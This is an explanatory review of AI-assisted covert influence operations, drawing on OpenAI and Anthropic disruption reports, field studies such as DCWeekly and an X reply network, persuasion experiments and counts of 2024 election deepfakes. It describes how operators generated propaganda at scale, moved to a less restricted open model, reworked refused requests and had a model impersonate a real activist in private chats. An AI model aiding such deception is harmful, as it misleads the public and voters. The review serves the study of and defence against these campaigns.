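The Rwandan network, which researchers at Clemson University had exposed, used ChatGPT to generate batches of comments in English, French and Kinyarwanda praising the governing Rwandan Patriotic Front. Some X accounts posted hundreds of tweets an hour, and sometimes many accounts posted the same tweet. With so many short texts on one theme, the model's wording became repetitive, which could help investigators recognize the texts. OpenAI banned the network's ChatGPT accounts in early July 2024, then banned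 the new accounts that replaced them.

OpenAI counted at least thousands of tweets, and none of those it found had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. The operators attached the same two or three hashtags to most of their posts, perhaps to push them into X's trending topics, where people who followed none of the accounts would see them. Some of the hashtags did enter the top ten in Rwanda at times, but the party's official account, with more than 300,000 followers, was also using one of them, and OpenAI could not determine how much the network had contributed. It called the operation "potentially" Category 2. The conclusion that election content reached few people is therefore less certain for Rwanda than for the other three networks, because likes on individual tweets are a poor measure of a campaign to make a hashtag trend.

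Engagement figures were also of limited use for two of the smaller cases. Tort Report's operators generated comments in Vietnamese that seemed designed for reporting independent media to Facebook and YouTube, presumably to get posts removed. Bet Bot's operators chatted about soccer on X and then apparently sent people gambling links in private messages. Some of those exchanges lasted several messages, although the recipients were often skeptical. Bet Bot was a spam network with no consistent politics, but an influence operation could use the same method, and outsiders would have just as much trouble seeing its private messages.

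The Corrupt Comment operation used accounts on X to criticize the Anti-Corruption Foundation of the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Most of the accounts had no followers and received no replies. OpenAI rated the operation Category 1.

### The hoax about a Russian bot

A hoax about AI spread further than any other deceptive activity in the October report. On 18 June 2024, an account on X posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll who had run out of credits for OpenAI's model. The message included an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration in English.

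OpenAI found that its models could not have produced the message. The code in it was invalid and contained the wrong model name, and somebody had apparently written it by hand. The person behind the account was probably in the United States and had earlier used OpenAI's models to pick arguments on subjects from motorcycles to whether the earth is flat. A screenshot of the hoax post showed five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, and journalists began to ask OpenAI about it. The company rated the hoax at the upper end of Category 3.

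OpenAI suggested that the hoax appealed to a belief that Russian trolls are human and sometimes laughably inept. People shared it because they found it funny or thought they had caught somebody. None of the networks of fake accounts managed to get their content shared in this way.

### Stop News and a rating that OpenAI lowered

Stop News was the only influence operation in the October report to reach Category 3. It originated in Russia, apparently at a marketing company, and OpenAI found it with the help of indicators from Meta. The operators ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK, and illustrated many articles and tweets with bright, cartoon-like DALL·E pictures. Most of their X accounts had only double-digit follower counts, and Meta reported a total following of 2,100 on Facebook and Instagram.

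OpenAI rated the operation higher because several local bodies, including a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and a Californian business association, appeared to have announced "information partnerships" with the fake outlets on their own websites. This had little to do with AI, but OpenAI took it as evidence that real people in different communities were dealing with the operation. OpenAI did not know how the partnerships had come about.

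They probably never existed. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later showed that the operators had likely exploited technical flaws to add the announcements without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) therefore lowered the company's assessment to Category 2, since the original had overstated the operation's reach. Operators can plant the signs of success that investigators look for, and in this case outsiders had to discover that they had done so.

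By then the operators had returned. They generated fewer images and more scripts for short videos, in which an AI-generated newsreader praised Russia's role in Africa. The YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, far more than anything in the 2024 cases. OpenAI found no evidence that people had shared the videos or that the media had cited them, and views alone do not raise an operation's rating on the scale.

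### Cases from June 2025 to August 2026

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks of all kinds. It chose which cases to publish, so the cases rated below are not a representative sample of influence operations.

| Reported | Operation | Apparent origin | Reach that OpenAI found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Storm-2035, after its return | Iran | 150–350 views for a typical tweet, no likes | 1 |
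| October 2025 | Stop News, after its return | Russia | 172 followers for the main X account, about 1,900 each on YouTube and TikTok | 2 |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon; Tech and Tariffs | China | Little or no engagement for most posts | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
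| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | False claims that drew fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

*Reach and Breakout Scale ratings as OpenAI assessed them.*

When Storm-2035 came back, its operators asked for about a dozen tweets at a time and posted them through accounts that posed as residents of the US, the UK, Ireland and Venezuela. OpenAI noted in *STORM-2035* (2025) that the operators now seemed to keep their lines of work more separate. In 2024 it had connected the tweets to an Instagram account and five websites, but this time it saw only activity on X. The lower rating may mean that the operation had shrunk, or that OpenAI could see less of it.

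The two Chinese campaigns of June 2026 dealt with American technology policy. In the first, the operators requested comments and comic strips blaming data centers for higher electricity bills, and posted them beside links to genuine news stories. The second produced cartoons about US tariffs, and related accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI devoted a separate report to the two campaigns, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), although they had almost no audience. OpenAI has a stake in the debate because it depends on data centers, but it did not inflate the campaigns' ratings.

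OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) provides some of the most useful evidence on what determines how many people see a post. The company had banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that published on X and Telegram. Some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered much more than the use of AI. Because the posts differed, this was not a clean experiment, but it was closer to one than a comparison of different operations.

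The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's help. The status reports described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. Operators of an earlier network, Sneer Review, had also used ChatGPT to write a performance review of their work, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). OpenAI learned from such documents about activities that didn't involve its models.

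In August 2026, OpenAI described an operation built around the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an Israeli think tank, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and published a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the institute. They did not use it for the articles on the institute's website, many of which were stolen. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles sampled had been copied from elsewhere.

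Fortune (2026) checked the list of experts and found people who had died before the institute was founded and a woman who had not known the site was using her name. The institute rejected the accusation that it was not a legitimate think tank. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

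### October 2026: ratings of 4 and 5

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, reported on the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines and the Russian operation Dark Clark. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) described them as the first high-impact influence campaigns that OpenAI had reported.

The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the US and Iran to real publications. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, mostly in small and medium-sized outlets that cover international affairs. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Presumably far fewer people read the planted articles. Johnson notes that the stories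 often drew few comments or reactions.

The same people also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention. They had similar AI help with their articles, which reached more people because editors published them. AI may still have contributed to that success, since the operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and prepare the pitches, and it is unknown whether editors would have accepted rougher drafts.

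Dark Clark was more elaborate. Its operators controlled the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. They used a fictitious manager named Mia Clark to hire local researchers and pay their salaries. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They produced much of the center's material themselves, whereas the Burke Institute had stolen other people's research. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026).

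The operators also forged leaks to suit local events. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim. In Ecuador, they spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.

In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. According to the operators, some schools complied and sent photographs. Lautman writes that OpenAI confirmed the resulting stories had appeared in Peruvian and Polish media, and that one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

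As far as OpenAI could see, ChatGPT played a fairly small part in this. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used it mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models. In some reports, the operators exaggerated their successes or took credit for events they had no part in, so the published articles, fact-checks and denials are better evidence of reach than these internal reports. OpenAI wrote that the two operations closely resembled "complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

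The rating of 5 therefore applies to the whole Dark Clark operation, which mostly ran without OpenAI's models, and it does not show that AI produced the reach. In 2024 OpenAI had sometimes rated only part of an operation. For Corrupt Comment, it assessed only "the activity that was related to the use of our models". Dark Clark would probably get a lower rating on that basis, though perhaps not the lowest. Antoniuk reports that its operators used ChatGPT to forge documents and write scripts for fake recordings, and that some of this material spread online.

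## Outside evidence on how much AI helped such campaigns

OpenAI could study only its own customers, and it rated their success itself. Researchers elsewhere have studied the question using website archives, posts on X, survey experiments and lists of known deepfakes. Their findings are easy to misread because AI could help a campaign in several ways, by letting each operator produce more, making the content more persuasive, or helping it reach more people. A campaign can produce much more while gaining almost no audience, which is roughly what happened to A2Z.

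### DCWeekly before and after AI

The best field study of AI's effect on a campaign's output is *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which examines DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed the site as part of a Russian influence operation. The Clemson researchers had already collected nearly everything it had published. The study uses 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 to compare the site before and after it adopted AI.

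Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word from a few outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day on, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere, often by Fox News. One article included a note crediting OpenAI's GPT-3. Other leaked notes revealed instructions to favor Republicans and to be cynical about NATO. The operators also had the model score source articles for importance, apparently to help choose what to rewrite.

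After the switch, DCWeekly published about 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase.

Coverage seems to have become broader as well. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate what share of each article dealt with each of 28 topics. They calculated each article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share for topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as the text divides more evenly among topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site covered more of them. The site also drew on a wider set of sources, however, and the researchers found that it wrote more about guns and crime even when they controlled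 for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

The researchers tested quality by showing 880 American adults articles about Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible whichever period's articles they read. The operators apparently increased their output without making the articles noticeably worse, although a sample of 20 articles could miss a small decline. Something else at the site, such as its staffing, may also have changed in September.

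The study did not measure how many people read DCWeekly, but the site helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the story, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues think the mass of rewritten news mainly helped the site look genuine when it published false stories like this one. If so, AI may have contributed to the story's success even though hardly anyone may have read the articles it wrote.

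### A network on X that changed models

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), by two of the same researchers, identified at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to other people's posts. The accounts posted more than 130,000 times between January and September 2024. They supported Trump, attacked four Democratic Senate candidates and backed the losing candidate in each of two Republican primaries. They also posted a lot about sports, probably as camouflage.

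The network on X averaged roughly 3,600 posts a week. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which employed about 400 people to influence American politics around the 2016 election, published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The comparison is rough because the network posted only short replies, whereas the Russian staff also made memes, wrote blogs and ran Facebook groups. Linvill and Warren nevertheless thought the network was probably much cheaper to run than the troll farms of 2016 and 2020. A researcher wrote on X that another automated network could easily be the work of one person, the German broadcaster DW reported.

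By mid-September the 686 accounts had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts, so the campaign failed by the measure of authentic engagement. The accounts posted only under real users' posts, where people could see the replies without following the accounts. A typical reply had several dozen views, which would come to several million across 130,000 posts. Linvill and Warren compare the replies to yard signs, which make a candidate look popular to people passing by. A yard sign can work without anybody responding to it, so likes are a poor test of whether the replies worked, but there is also no evidence that they influenced anyone.

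Messages that the operators posted by mistake show that they started with an OpenAI model and switched in June 2024 to a publicly available model with fewer restrictions. The network's output rose sharply that month. The televised debate between Biden and Trump was also in June, so the campaign calendar may explain the increase better than the new model does. Linvill and Warren do not report whether OpenAI had banned the operators. A ban like the one that interrupted A2Z has much less effect on operators who can run an open model themselves.

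### Persuasion in survey experiments

Data from real campaigns seldom show whether anyone changed their mind, so researchers have turned to experiments. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran an early one in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, and reported it in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles from covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. They then asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the main claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall.

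| What respondents had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 article, with a prompt improved by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |

*Results from Goldstein and colleagues, averaged over the six topics.*

When the researchers improved the prompts and counted only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That figure is probably too high for real use, since they chose the best articles by respondents' reactions, which an operator would not know in advance. With a little human help, GPT-3 was about as persuasive as the human propagandists. This matters more for the cost of propaganda than for its persuasive power, because the operators already had articles that persuaded readers.

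Later experiments tested conversation, which propagandists could not previously offer to large numbers of people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In the version published in Science, a 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

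Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common fear about AI propaganda, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better, although many of its claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive setup would move people by 15.9 points and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. A small open model, with a second program choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, did about as well as GPT-4o. Operators might therefore not need a leading company's model to get this effect.

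In a Nature study, Lin and colleagues tested whether AI chatbots could change people's choices in real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Harris or Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect lasted a month. The chats influenced people who opposed the candidate more than those already in favor. Political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Lin and colleagues found larger effects in Canada and Poland. The largest effects, in double digits, were among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, as Scientific American also reported.

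### Why persuasion does not establish reach

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the audience. Hackenburg's participants were paid and talked with an AI model for nine minutes on average. Lin's participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A covert operation has to find people who will pay attention to a stranger, usually while others argue the opposite.

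The average effect on a population is roughly the share of people reached, times the change in each person, times the fraction of that change that lasts. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points and 40% of the effect survives. An operation that got one adult in a thousand to take part would move the national average by 0.004 points. If it reached one in ten, the average would move by 0.4 points, enough to matter in a close race. The experiments give good estimates of the change per person and how long it lasts, but not of how many people an operation could reach. Most of the operations OpenAI reported reached very few people.

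Hackenburg and colleagues write that their results may be limited most by whether people will hold long political conversations with AI outside a survey, which they call a "critical bottleneck." Their participants continued for about seven turns when two were enough to earn the fee, which suggests that some people enjoy such discussions. But someone who enjoys one during a paid survey may still not answer an unknown account on X.

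### Counting AI in the 2024 elections

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's worldwide database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For instance, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to talk to voters. Four of the remaining cases were financial scams.

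Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making any of the deceptive items without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The fake Biden robocall took 20 minutes and cost $1 to produce, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, but a voice impersonator could also have recorded it. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a News Literacy Project count in which simple fakes made without AI appeared seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the US election.

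The cost argument is convincing for a single video or recording, but not for 130,000 individually written replies, where the savings come from volume. WIRED's list also includes only cases that somebody noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many may be missing. It counts each case once, regardless of how many people saw it.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, looked at elections more broadly. In May 2024 it reported signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. For the British general election that July, it counted 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). A passage quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections?*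 describes the volume of such content in the US campaign as "far higher" but still moderate.

In evidence to the British Parliament, the Alan Turing Institute said AI had not meaningfully affected election results in 2024 because there was little misleading AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and because people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message. However, the institute counted viral cases, so it would miss a campaign of many small posts. Its conclusion about results also leaves out other harms, such as partisan hostility, which researchers who spoke to PolitiFact thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up.

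Meta said in December 2024 that AI content on elections, politics and social issues had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated on its platforms during that year's major elections. That figure counts only the AI content that fact-checkers chose to examine and could recognize as AI. Most of the operators OpenAI described published opinions while posing as ordinary citizens, and such posts usually contain nothing to fact-check.

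US intelligence agencies judged in September 2024, six weeks before the vote, that AI was helping foreign governments speed up their influence efforts but had not yet transformed them. This assessment of foreign governments' methods did not measure voters' opinions or cover domestic campaigns, and Linvill and Warren suspected that the network on X was a domestic campaign.

### Whether distribution is the limit

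Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the results of 2024 were modest because AI makes false content easier to create but not to distribute, and extra content competes for the same attention. They also argue that misinformation mostly succeeds with people who already share its outlook, and that these people will accept a crude fake. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI was not behind two of the most prominent falsehoods of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people predicted a flood of AI misinformation when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and again when Meta released LLaMA in 2023, and that neither prediction came true. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* adds that alarm about AI could itself weaken trust in democracy.

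Their explanation fits most of OpenAI's cases, including the Rybar posts that did well or badly depending on who posted them. It is weaker as a prediction, because cheaper content can also help with distribution. Goldstein and colleagues note that propagandists can spend what they save on writing on better fake accounts and websites. They could also buy advertisements, which OpenAI thought had been a main source of engagement for a scam it investigated. The network on X got its several million views by having a model write replies under other people's posts, so the generated content was itself the means of distribution.

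Other researchers doubt that anyone knows how many such campaigns exist. In 2023 Filippo Menczer and colleagues found more than a thousand AI-driven accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams. Menczer explains in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* that they could identify the accounts because the programmers had carelessly let some telltale posts through. The Clemson researchers also relied on leaked messages, so outside studies probably overrepresent careless operators, as OpenAI's reports do, though this does not show that large hidden campaigns exist.

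The evidence is also dated. DCWeekly used GPT-3, and even the models of 2024 are far behind those available now. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a much stronger result than AI matching a propagandist's article. More persuasive AI would not by itself find operators an audience, but it would have a greater effect on each person reached, so operators could do more with a small, well-chosen audience.

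### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the content attracted little or no authentic engagement. Anthropic stopped several operations before they had time to build an audience, so it's unclear how they would have done if left alone.

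| Operation | Reach that Anthropic found | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | 8,913 articles, mostly with little engagement | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts on X, no breakout | 2 |
| Exiled Iranian opposition group | The group's own media and supporting accounts | 2 |
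| Fabricated news for rural Bangladesh | Videos on several platforms, no wider audience found | 3 |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | 3 |
| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake influencer accounts on several platforms | 3 |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts, repeated by local news outlets | 4 |

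*Breakout Scale ratings as Anthropic assessed them.*

These ratings are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because its videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had spread further. OpenAI put STOIC in Category 2 on similar evidence.

AI greatly increased these campaigns' output. A single Claude account produced the French agency's articles in about 20 languages for some 70 websites. One man ran the Bangladeshi operation, using 29 accounts and a program that requested invented stories in batches.

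The widest reach came through outlets that already had an audience. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, set up the Central African radio station in 2017, years before Claude existed. In the ninth case, which Anthropic did not rate, people working for Russian state media used Claude to edit and translate material for outlets such as Sputnik and RT, and some of the text went on air. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view of distribution, although it also shows that AI can be useful to propagandists who already have an audience.

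The Iranian opposition case is harder to judge by audience. Its operators, whom Anthropic linked to the MEK, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved. This resembles the persuasion experiments more closely than anything in OpenAI's 2024 reports does, although the contacts had not agreed to take part and believed they were talking to someone they knew. The Category 2 rating is based on the group's public channels, and Anthropic does not report whether the private conversations changed anyone's mind.
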